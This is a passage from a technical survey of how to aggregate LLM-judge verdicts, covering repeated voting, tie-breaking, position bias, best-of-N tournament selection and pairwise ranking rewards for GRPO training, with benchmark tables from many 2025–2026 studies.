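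J1 improved more on the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has about 12,700 pairs of right and wrong answers. Its average accuracy rose from 54.4% to 58.8%, while the share of pairs it got right in neither order stayed at about 21%. The version rewarded only for being right in both orders was more consistent, but its average accuracy was no better, at 58.3%, and the share of pairs it got right in neither order rose to 27%.

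### Training for order invariance

Xu, Zhou and colleagues found that judges, including those trained with reinforcement learning, become less consistent as the questions get harder. They interpret the changed verdicts on hard pairs as guessing, although position bias can also cause them. Even J1's 70-billion-parameter version changed its verdict on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the two responses were swapped.

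The training method changes how GRPO calculates advantages. The judge makes 32 attempts at each pair, 16 in each order. Each attempt's advantage is the sum of two terms, one comparing its reward with the rewards of all 32 attempts and the other comparing it with those of the 16 in the same order. Suppose the judge is right every time in one order and wrong every time in the other. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders as separate examples, and all the attempts in each order have the same reward, so the judge would learn nothing from this pair. In the new method, the comparison across all 32 gives the right verdicts an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1, so training pushes against the position bias.

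The method worked better than showing the judge both orders as separate examples. With the same number of attempts per example and twice the training time, that approach reached 51.7% on JudgeBench, counting only pairs judged correctly in both orders, compared with 56.9% for J4R. Its average accuracy over the two orders was 62.9%, slightly below CompassJudger's 64.7%, so training made the judge more consistent but not more accurate. Using only the comparison across all 32 attempts left accuracy at its starting value of 49.1%.

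A judge can become more consistent and still lean more strongly towards one position. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score two answers shown together. The share of pairs with the same outcome in both orders rose from 77.1% to 84.5%. Before training, the judge's inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer on 13.0% of pairs and the second on 9.9%. Afterwards, they favoured the first on 5.4% and the second on 10.1%. The overall lean therefore went from about 3 points towards the first answer to 4.7 points towards the second. Chen and colleagues did not test repeated votes, so their results don't show how much voting would have helped before or after training.

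### Ties before and after training

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version of J1, which scores answers from 0 to 10. It sometimes gives both answers in a pair the same score, and these ties count as errors. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter judge before and after training. The last column shows what its accuracy would be if a coin toss settled each tie.

| Benchmark | Training | Ties | Accuracy | Accuracy with coin tosses |
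|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Before | 25.1% | 42.9% | 55.5% |
| PPE Correctness | After | 9.4% | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| JudgeBench | Before | 26.9% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| JudgeBench | After | 8.0% | 57.7% | 61.7% |

Training adds 3 points on PPE Correctness and 2 on JudgeBench when ties are broken by coin toss. Without the coin tosses, it appears to add about 11 points on both benchmarks, mostly because it reduces the number of ties.

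Averaging several scores for each answer also breaks ties. An answer with scores of 8, 8 and 7 has a lower average than one with 8, 8 and 9, but a single call would often give both an 8. Even if averaging broke ties no better than chance, it would add 12.6 points to the base judge's accuracy on PPE Correctness and only 4.7 points to the trained judge's. This calculation is the clearest before-and-after evidence that training shrinks the aggregation gain. It assumes the base judge's scores vary enough between calls to break its ties, and it applies only to pointwise scoring.

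Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores per answer for the trained judges. On PPE Correctness, accuracy rose from 55.8% with one sampled score to 60.7% for the 8B judge, and from 64.9% to 74.8% for the 70B judge. The 70B judge gave tied scores on 13.7% of pairs when it always chose the most likely next word. Breaking those ties at random would have raised its accuracy to about 72%, so about 7 of the 10 points it gained could come from breaking ties.

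### What extra votes add after training

Results with repeated votes are also available for three other sets of trained judges. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) presents two judges, RRM-7B and RRM-32B, which started from Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. *MR. Judge* reports results with five and ten votes for its judges of answers about images. Xu, Zhou and colleagues sampled up to 30 verdicts from J4R.

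The table compares their results. "PPE reasoning" is the average of three parts of PPE: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), MATH, and GPQA (graduate-level science). The last column shows the gain as a share of the single-verdict error rate. The gains are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Judge | Starting model | Training | Benchmark | Votes | One verdict | Combined | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
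| J1 8B, pairwise | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RL | PPE reasoning | 32 | 62.9% | 66.6% | 3.7 | 10% |
| J1 70B, pairwise | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | RL | PPE reasoning | 32 | 77.0% | 78.2% | 1.2 | 5% |
| J1 8B, pointwise | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RL | PPE reasoning | 32 | 59.1% | 63.4% | 4.3 | 11% |
| J1 70B, pointwise | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | RL | PPE reasoning | 32 | 70.6% | 78.7% | 8.1 | 27% |
| RRM-7B | R1-distilled Qwen 7B | RL | PPE reasoning | 5 | 70.8% | 72.4% | 1.6 | 5% |
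| RRM-32B | R1-distilled Qwen 32B | RL | PPE reasoning | 5 | 80.7% | 81.7% | 1.0 | 5% |
| RRM-7B | R1-distilled Qwen 7B | RL | RewardBench | 16 | 82.2% | 84.8% | 2.6 | 15% |
| RRM-32B | R1-distilled Qwen 32B | RL | RewardBench | 16 | 91.2% | 91.9% | 0.7 | 8% |
| J4R | CompassJudger-7B | RL | JudgeBench, both orders | 30 | 56.9% | 64.9% | 8.1 | 19% |
| MR. Judge 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Examples, then RL | VL-RewardBench | 10 | 72.2% | 76.3% | 4.1 | 15% |
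| MR. Judge 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Examples, then RL | VL-RewardBench | 10 | 75.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 | 16% |

*Reward Reasoning Model* reports that RRM-7B averages 70.3% on PPE with a single verdict, but the three scores actually average 70.8%. The gain over a single verdict is therefore 1.6 points rather than 2.1.

The pairwise J1 and RRM judges gained little from voting, as we would expect if training had made their verdicts decisive. Over all of PPE, including human preferences, 32 votes added only 1.5 points for J1 8B and 0.8 for J1 70B. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, another judge trained partly with reinforcement learning, gained even less. Whitehouse and colleagues list its average on PPE reasoning as 63.1% with a single verdict, and *Reward Reasoning Model* lists it as 63.6% with 32 votes. It reached 65.0% when a second reward model helped to combine the votes.

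Other results show that voting can still help considerably after reinforcement learning. Ten votes added about four points to both MR. Judge models. For the 7B model, that is close to the 5.2 points it had gained from reinforcement learning after its training on examples. Voting raised J1 8B's score on mathematics by 6.6 points, from 70.0% to 76.6%, but its score on human preferences by only 0.3. A judge checking a long calculation can make a mistake in one attempt but not the next, whereas a preference for a certain style is likely to reappear every time.

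J4R's gain of 8.1 points is the largest for a pairwise judge, but it was measured with a stricter test that makes gains look larger. A pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. If a judge has a 75% chance of being right in each order, it is right in both 56% of the time. Taking the majority of nine votes in each order raises that to 90%, a gain of 34 points, while accuracy in a single order rises by 20 points. Still, repeated votes in the same order cannot remove a fixed position bias, so the gain shows that some of J4R's errors were random.

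These gains do not contradict the prediction that training shrinks the benefit of voting, because they do not show how much the starting models would have gained. For J4R, the missing figure is CompassJudger's accuracy with 30 votes. If it is above 57.2%, the gain from voting was larger before training, as predicted. If it is as high as 64.9%, CompassJudger would have matched J4R when both used 30 votes.

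### Knockouts and Elo ratings with a trained judge

*Reward Reasoning Model* also tested whether a round robin improves on a knockout. Another model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, and the RRM judges picked one. They used either a knockout or Elo ratings, with one or eight votes on each pair. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct and how many calls each design needs, assuming the round robin is complete.

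| Design | Calls | RRM-7B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one vote | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Elo, one vote | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout, eight votes | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Elo, eight votes | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

Elo did better than the knockout in all four comparisons, but never by more than 0.3 points. With eight votes per pair, its lead fell from 0.3 points to 0.1 for both judges. A round robin and repeated votes both reduce the effect of random errors, so it makes sense that each helps less when the other is already used. Going from 7 calls to 224 improved accuracy by only about half a point. These differences are too small to show that Elo is generally better, and the experiment did not include Borda, Copeland or Kemeny.

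Voting helped the knockout more when the questions were harder and there were more answers. The judges chose from 32 answers to each question in PPE's three reasoning sets. Five votes per match raised the average accuracy of the chosen answer from 66.8% to 68.2% for RRM-7B and from 77.4% to 79.7% for RRM-32B. The larger judge gained more in this knockout, although it had gained less when judging single pairs. A knockout with 32 answers has five rounds, so a correct answer may have to win several matches, and small improvements in each can add up.

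### Judges without special training

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) reports the largest gain for a judge without special training. Averaging several scores from GPT-5.4 raised its accuracy by 9.8 points, at five times the cost of a single score. Adding task-specific criteria to the prompt raised accuracy by 3.0 points at almost no extra cost, and combining the two methods brought it to 83.6%.

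A later version, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), reports up to 85.8% for the same combination, 13.5 points above a baseline of 72.3%. If GPT-5.4's original baseline was about the same, averaging removed roughly a third of its errors, a larger share than for any trained judge in the table.

This does not prove that training shrinks the gain. The method averages pointwise scores, so part of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties. Among the trained judges, the fairest comparison is with the pointwise J1 70B, where averaging removed 27% of the errors. Averaging removed only 5% of the errors of J1's pairwise version on the same questions, so the scoring format can matter as much as the training. Lail and Markham also found that small models benefited disproportionately from averaging, so model size is another difference to control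 for.

Voting also cannot replace everything a judge learns in training. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested judges on people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. A majority vote of eight untrained judges agreed with the human labels 47.9% and 50.4% of the time on the paper's two measures. A single Qwen3-8B judge reached 50.5% and 55.8% after training on human preferences with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. This does not test the prediction, because the panel combined different models and the single judge was trained without reinforcement learning. But it fits the idea that training on the right labels can correct a bias that the judges share, which voting cannot do.

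### Other reasons why gains differ

A judge with high accuracy has little room to improve. RRM-32B could gain at most 8.8 points on RewardBench, compared with 17.8 for RRM-7B. Measuring the share of errors removed helps account for this difference, but it treats every error as fixable. On PPE's human preferences, J1 70B scored 66.3% with one verdict and 67.0% with 32, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.0%. People disagree about such pairs, so the realistic ceiling may be far below 100%. A judge picking from several answers also can't succeed if none of them is right.

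The gain also depends on the number of votes. J4R's accuracy rose by 1.0 point with two votes, 5.1 with four, 7.2 with nine and 8.1 with thirty. A study that stopped at four votes would have reported less than two thirds of the gain seen with thirty. In theory, two votes should add nothing, because every split is a tie that has to be broken at random. The one-point rise may therefore come from a difference in sampling or tie-breaking.

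Temperature can affect the measured gain from voting. For J1's pairwise results, Whitehouse and colleagues compared one verdict at temperature zero with 32 verdicts at temperature 1, so the gain includes the effect of changing the temperature. In their pointwise results for J1 8B, averaging 32 scores added 5.9 points on PPE as a whole compared with a single score at temperature zero, but 4.6 compared with one at temperature 1. Using the same high temperature before and after training would not remove the problem entirely. Reinforcement learning optimised J1 on outputs sampled at temperature 1, whereas the base judge may reason worse at that temperature and make more errors that voting can correct.

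Some calls also end without a readable verdict, and a vote can ignore those calls. Suppose a judge always reaches the same verdict on a given pair, is right on 70% of pairs, and fails at random to state its verdict in 5% of calls. A single call is right 66.5% of the time, and voting over a few more calls raises this to almost 70% solely by making a missing verdict less likely.

Base judges may benefit more from this repair. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right in exactly one order on 45.1% of JudgeBench pairs, but its verdict changed with the order on only 37.4%. On the other 7.7%, the call in the other order probably gave no readable verdict. The corresponding figure is 2.8% for J1 and 0.1% for the version rewarded for consistency. So if voting helps less after training, part of the reason could be that the judge has learned to finish its answer properly.

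Reinforcement learning can also make unreadable verdicts more common. In early versions of *MR. Judge*, responses grew longer during training, and some repeated themselves or never reached a verdict. Giving no reward to responses longer than 1,024 tokens fixed this. Xu, Zhou and colleagues found systematic formatting problems in two other trained judges, JudgeLRM-7B and RM-R1-Distill-7B. RM-R1-Distill-7B was right in both orders on only 16.3% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with the 25% expected from independent guesses. A fair comparison should report unreadable verdicts separately and measure the gain only on the readable ones.

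The starting model also matters. CompassJudger was already a judge, and the models behind RRM had already learned to reason, so both may have lost some of their variety before the training studied here. The RRM judges and their starting models are public, so other researchers could compare them directly, but this would show only what judge training adds to a model that already reasons. A comparison meant to measure the effect of the whole process should start from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, as J1 and JudgeLRM did.

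## Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, the user receives only the top-ranked answer, so a judge's mistakes matter only if they change which answer comes first. Every call to the judge also adds to the cost of a single reply. Neither a judge's accuracy on a standard benchmark nor its overall agreement with reference scores shows how well it will pick the best answer.

### Why a judge with a good correlation can choose badly

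Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. All four came from large Llama models, so they were often similar in quality. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data, which many developers would accept. Landesberg then measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice the judge achieved:

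$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's pick} - \text{random pick}}{\text{best answer} - \text{random pick}}$$

Each term is an average reference score. Recovery was only 21.0%, and the judge picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick.

One reason is that some prompts get better answers than others from every model. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Agreement about these differences raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27.

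The other reason is ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, and the final choice was then random.

Including obviously bad answers can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the good answers. Recovery also varied by judge, from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2 on a smaller set of 500 prompts.

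Comparing answers directly instead of scoring them separately cut the tie rate on 7,000 pairs from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. On 3,662 of these pairs, the judge's separate scores were tied although the reference scores differed. The pairwise verdicts named a winner on almost all of them and were right 78.5% of the time, so direct comparison detected differences that the judge's separate scores had missed.

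The evidence for choosing among four answers is mixed. Counting wins with Borda's rule gave a recovery of 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for scoring each answer separately, but hardly any prompts had all six comparisons. When Landesberg ran complete round robins, pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring and used at least twice as many tokens. Recovery was 12.3% rather than 26.2% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% rather than 79.8% with GPT-5 on 40. These samples are small, and GPT-5's separate scores did far better on them than in the main study, so the experiments are hard to reconcile. Developers should therefore test pairwise selection on the actual task before paying for it.

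### Trained judges against reward models

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used JETTS, a Salesforce benchmark, to test ten trained judges on three tasks they would do in a running system: choosing the best of ten complete answers, choosing between partial answers while a model is still writing, and writing criticism to help a model revise. The questions covered mathematics, programming and following instructions.

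For the first task, the judge compared all 45 pairs of answers in both orders, which took 90 calls. An answer earned one point for each pair it won in both orders and half a point for each pair where the verdict changed with the order. The answer with the most points won. Borda and Copeland always give the same ranking when there is one vote in each order.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much the judge's choices improved on the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. A score of 1 means the judge chose the best answer every time, and a negative score means its choices were worse than that baseline.

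| Selector | Score |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best scalar reward model | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

Two of the largest judges beat the best scalar reward model, but they needed 90 calls, compared with ten scores for the reward model. The reward model had at most 27 billion parameters and still beat all the smaller judges. On mathematics, no judge reliably beat a majority vote over the final answers, which needs no judge. Most judges made results worse on programming problems.

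Skywork-Critic's two sizes differ by only four percentage points on RewardBench but by much more on JETTS. RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often use differences in style, whereas JETTS takes all the answers from one model. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges of research agents were less accurate when picking the one sound result from a set with four to seven flawed ones than when judging a single pair. Some drop is unavoidable, because each additional flawed result is another chance for an error.

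In the other two tasks, a 7B reward model that scores individual steps was better than any judge at guiding partial answers, and no judge's criticism was worth the extra computation. All ten judges learned from example judgments or preference pairs, so these results may not apply to newer judges trained with reinforcement learning.

### Voting by aspect in a knockout

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, replace the general question of which answer is better with several narrower ones:

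1. A model writes eight answers, which enter a knockout.
2. In each match, a judge compares the two answers on five aspects in separate calls. The aspects include logical soundness, factual accuracy and calculation errors. The judge sees the pair in both orders for each aspect and may express no preference. If the two orders give conflicting verdicts, a coin toss decides that aspect's vote.
3. The answer with more votes advances, and a coin toss settles any tie.

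Seven matches, each judged on five aspects in two orders, take 70 calls. To see whether the aspects matter, Guan and Du also ran the knockout with a general question, asked either once or five times per match in each order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. AIME and HMMT are mathematics contests, HLE is a set of very difficult academic questions, and the chess task is to give a legal move.

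| Answers from | Test | Majority vote, no judge | General question, 14 calls | General question, 70 calls | Five aspects, 70 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AIME | 66.0 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | HMMT | 26.9 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | HLE | 12.0 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Chess | 52.7 | 59.3 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AIME | 96.7 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 |
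| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HMMT | 50.5 | 47.3 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 48.0 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chess | 99.0 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 98.7 |

Voting by aspect beat majority voting in seven of the eight rows. Asking the general question did worse than majority voting on all four tests of Gemini's answers, even with 70 calls. The judge in those tests was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the one that wrote the answers. A knockout lets such a judge eliminate a correct answer that most of the attempts agree on.

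Much of the benefit doesn't depend on comparing answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy on AIME was already 78.0% when the same judge approved or rejected each answer separately on the same five aspects, which takes 40 calls.

Guan and Du also ran all 28 comparisons for each of GPT-5.2's 300 chess problems and chose the Copeland winner. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with the knockout to 75.7%. Luck in the draw doesn't explain the difference, since five random draws of the knockout gave between 68.7% and 71.3%. At least one of the eight answers was correct on 80% of the problems, so the knockout missed 30 problems it could have got right. Copeland recovered a net 17 of them. The knockout therefore left more than half of the avoidable errors uncorrected on this task, although Guan and Du conclude that a knockout captures most of the available information. The full comparison takes 280 calls per problem with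 both orders, four times as many as the knockout.

The draw matters most when few answers are correct. The judge's majority preferred the correct chess move in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. If only one of eight answers is correct, it has to win three such matches in a row, which happens about 68% of the time. When several are correct, losing one early has little effect, because another can still win.

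### Combining comparisons with popularity

Majority voting uses only the number of solutions that reach each final answer, while a pairwise tournament may ignore that number. Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Consistency*, combine the two. Their method first groups solutions by final answer. The judge then gives each solution $i$ a separate score $h_i$, and estimates the probability $p_{ij}$ that solution $i$ is better than solution $j$. The score of answer $k$ is

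$$\mu \sum_{i \in k} h_i \;+\; \sum_{l} \operatorname{mean}_{i \in k,\, j \in l}(p_{ij}) \;-\; \sum_j \frac{1}{n_j} \operatorname{Var}_{i \in k}\!\left(\sqrt{p_{ij}}\right)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of solutions with the same final answer as $j$. The first part is a weighted majority vote, and $\mu$, usually 0.5, sets its weight. If every $h_i$ were 1 and the other parts were missing, it would be ordinary majority voting. The second part is a soft version of Borda's rule, which adds up probabilities instead of wins and gives each rival answer equal weight.

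The third part penalises an answer when the solutions that support it fare differently against the same rival. Suppose two solutions support an answer. If each has a 50% chance of being better than a rival solution, there is no penalty. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the penalty lowers it to 40%.

To limit the number of model calls, the method usually compares only the four most common answers, with a few solutions representing each. Comparing the six resulting pairs in both orders takes at least 12 calls, plus one call per solution to score it separately.

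The main test used solutions that many models had written for four mathematics contests. Yao and colleagues also applied Copeland, Elo and Bradley-Terry to the same pairwise judgments. The first column of results below shows the average across the four contests, using half of the available solutions. The other two columns use only AIME 2025 solutions from the weakest ten or thirty models.

| Method | All models | Weakest 10 | Weakest 30 |
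|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95.0% | 43.0% | 83.3% |
| Weighted majority vote | 96.9% | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Copeland | 81.3% | 59.3% | 63.7% |
| Elo | 75.2% | 46.3% | 44.7% |
| Bradley-Terry | 83.0% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| Soft Borda plus weighted vote | 97.0% | 58.0% | 91.7% |
| Joint Consistency | 97.4% | 59.7% | 90.0% |

Copeland and Bradley-Terry do much worse than Joint Consistency in two of the columns, probably mainly because they treat every distinct answer as one candidate, however many solutions reached it, rather than because of how they count comparisons. Ignoring popularity hurts their results with stronger models, where it is a good guide to the right answer. With the weakest ten models it is a poor guide, and both rules do about as well as Joint Consistency. Elo has a further handicap because Yao and colleagues set its update size to 400, far above the usual values, so the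 last few comparisons dominate its ratings.

The formula also lets the comparisons decide the result only when the weighted vote is close. With 114 solutions, half of those available for an AIME question, the weighted vote can contribute up to 57 points, while the comparisons among four answers contribute at most 4. The disagreement penalty raised average accuracy only slightly, from 96.9% to 97.1%, across all the settings with the full set of models.

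The gains were larger when a single model wrote all the solutions, as in ordinary best-of-N selection. When Qwen3-32B wrote 64 solutions per question and GPT-OSS-20B judged them, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 80.2% with majority voting, 83.4% with the weighted vote and 90.9% with Joint Consistency.

Comparing more answers did not always help. On eight especially hard questions, Yao and colleagues turned off the weighted vote and varied how many of the most common answers the judge compared. Comparing four answers was 85.6% accurate and cost $1.85 in judging. Comparing twenty cost $38.75 and was only 63.1% accurate, about the same as a weighted vote that cost $0.83. Rare answers are usually wrong, so including more of them gives the judge more wrong answers that it might choose.

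### Ranking programs and rewriting them

Majority voting needs final answers that a computer can match, and two correct programs may share hardly any code. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, use pairwise comparisons for such problems, and use the judge's comments to improve the candidates as well:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 programs.
2. The same model compares each program with four others, chosen at random and shown in random order. It names a winner or a tie and writes a sentence about each program.
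3. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks the programs.
4. The top five programs stay, and the bottom five drop out. The model rewrites each of the top fifteen using the comments, which brings the total back to 20.
5. After three such rounds, the model compares each program with ten others, and the one with the highest Bradley-Terry score wins.

This takes 285 calls per problem, 220 of them comparisons. On 192 competition problems, the share solved rose from 61% with a single program to 72% with Bradley-Terry selection from the original 20, and to 83% after the rewriting. The table shows results on the 64 hardest problems and includes two alternative methods that replace comparisons with separate verdicts on whether each program is correct.

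| Method | Total calls | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| A single program | 1 | 11% |
| Comparisons, original programs | 60 | 23% |
| Separate verdicts, original programs | 300 | 26% |
| Six rounds of revision, then separate verdicts | 300 | 41% |
| OpenDeepThink | 285 | 50% |

On the original programs, separate verdicts did slightly better than comparisons but used seven times as many judge calls, so neither format is clearly better. Zhou and colleagues attribute the last nine-point difference to better selection, because the average revised program was about equally good under both methods (33% and 36% correct). However, these averages don't show how many problems had at least one correct program to choose from under each method.

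They also report that comparisons were right on 86% of 500 pairs with one correct and one incorrect program, while separate verdicts were right on 59%. That test counts a pair as a failure whenever both programs receive the same verdict. If a coin toss settled those ties, separate verdicts would be right on about 79% of pairs, and the advantage of comparisons would shrink from 27 points to 7.

In a test on 82 HLE questions, the method started from 12 answers and used 108 comparisons. After two rounds of rewriting, the Bradley-Terry pick's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 54.3%, while the accuracy of a majority vote over the same answers rose by 3.1 points. Rewriting made the majority answer correct more often, but the judge chose worse from the new set. Its picks improved in mathematics, biology and physics and got worse in the humanities and social sciences, a group with only eight questions.

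### Better rules or more calls

All three of Guan and Du's knockouts used the same rule, so their results separate the effect of extra calls from that of different questions. Increasing the calls from 14 to 70 while keeping the general question raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points for GPT-5.2's answers and 1.0 for Gemini's. Using the 70 calls to ask about five aspects instead added another 8.6 and 4.1 points. Repetition therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement over the 14-call knockout. Comparing additional pairs had hardly helped the RRM judges on mathematics, but on the chess problems the full round robin added 5.7 points.

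*BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of selecting from the same set of answers. Llama-3.1-8B wrote and judged answers to four reasoning benchmarks. Majority voting was right 58.4% of the time. Using up to three judge votes per pair, in random order, raised this to 60.3%, and a more elaborate method that also decides which answers to compare next reached 60.5%. The simpler use of the judge therefore achieved almost all of the gain.

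The tokens used for judge calls could also go toward generating more answers, which majority voting can combine without using more tokens. Chang and colleagues gave every method the same limit of about 4,000 tokens per question, including the text that the judge reads. A fixed schedule of comparisons reached 58.9%, only slightly better than the 58.6% of a majority vote that kept sampling until the answers agreed. Their own method, BOSS, reached 60.5% by adapting to each question. It stops when one answer clearly dominates, generates more answers while new ones keep appearing, and calls the judge only when the same few answers keep recurring.

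Concentrating calls on close decisions also works when the judge scores each answer separately. On 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores per answer raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%, but increased the number of calls per prompt from four to 20. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls.

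## Using aggregated rankings as rewards in training

In best-of-N selection, a judge's mistake affects one reply. In reinforcement learning, the verdicts change the model itself, so a repeated mistake can become a habit. The usual algorithm is GRPO, introduced earlier, which turns the rewards $r_i$ for a group of answers to one prompt, often eight, into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

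The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the probability of an answer's tokens up or down. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, to keep one round of updates from changing the model too much. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets the limits at a rise of 30% and a fall of 20%.

Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Only the relative spacing of the rewards affects the advantages, and that spacing depends on how a developer turns verdicts into numbers.

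### From verdicts to advantages

In the earlier example, each pair receives ten votes. A beats B 6–4, B beats C 9–1, C beats A 7–3, and all three beat D. The table shows the resulting advantages under three ways of computing the reward.

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes won | 0.49 | 1.23 | −0.25 | −1.48 |
| Opponents beaten by a majority | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Answers ranked below it by ranked pairs | −0.45 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −1.34 |

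Training would reinforce A under the first two rewards and discourage it under the third. A developer can also compare each answer with fixed reference answers, called anchors, rather than with the other answers, and count how many anchors it beats.

Rewards based on rank always have the same spacing, however much the answers differ in quality. If a ranking of eight answers has no ties, the top four get advantages of 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22, and the bottom four get the same values, negated. When all eight are equally good, the order is random, but the updates are as large as on any other prompt. Vote counts preserve more of the relative gaps, although GRPO still rescales them to the same overall size.

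Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *ArenaRL* that when a judge scores each answer separately, the scores bunch together as the model improves, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. The random variation in the judge's scores was then about as large as the differences between answers, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies both. Comparing answers directly should give a clearer signal, but the verdicts can contradict each other.

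### Removing cycles

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, remove contradictions before computing rewards. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), has four steps:

1. The judge compares every pair of answers. Each win becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie adds no arrow.
2. A greedy procedure puts the answers in order. It moves any answer with no remaining losses to the front and any answer with no remaining wins to the back. If there are none, it takes the answer with the most wins minus losses and places it next from the front.
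3. The method deletes every arrow that points against this order, which removes all cycles.
4. Each answer's reward is its number of wins minus its number of losses among the remaining arrows.

The procedure takes less than a millisecond for up to eight answers, and the resulting order approximates Kemeny's.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also measure the share of prompts with at least one cycle, which they call the cycle incidence rate. On RewardBench 2, with four answers per prompt, the rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The other judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, had rates in roughly the same range. A judge that picked winners at random would produce a cycle on 62.5% of such prompts.

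A low cycle rate is not always a good sign, because a judge that always declares a tie never produces a cycle. Qwen3-32B had a cycle rate of 2.3% when prompted to declare a tie if in any doubt, compared with 5.7% to 6.7% under three prompts that encouraged it to pick a winner. But its accuracy was only 76.8%, compared with 82.0% to 85.7% under the other three.

The experiments tested TCR as a reward by training Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO, a close variant of GRPO, on 1,000 prompts from real users. Qwen3-32B was the judge. The table shows the average of five training runs, with the standard deviation for Arena-Hard.

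| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B | WritingBench, 14B | Arena-Hard, 8B | WritingBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 7.95 | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 7.65 |
| Separate scores | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 8.12 | 50.2 ± 1.1 | 7.86 |
| Listwise ranking | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 8.24 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 8.11 |
| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 8.44 | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 8.39 |
| Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 8.32 | 50.9 ± 1.5 | 8.19 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 8.56 | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 8.37 |

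For the larger model, all three pairwise rewards clearly beat separate scores on Arena-Hard, but the differences among the three are much less certain. TCR's lead over Elo, 52.9 to 52.0, is smaller than either method's standard deviation.

They also tested HodgeRank, and its result shows how much of such a gap can be chance. HodgeRank finds the scores whose differences best fit the judge's verdicts by least squares. When the judge has compared every pair, these scores are wins minus losses, divided by the number of answers. After GRPO's normalisation, HodgeRank and win rate should therefore produce the same training signal, except perhaps in how they treat ties. Yet HodgeRank reached 52.5 and win rate 51.6, a gap as large as TCR's lead over Elo.

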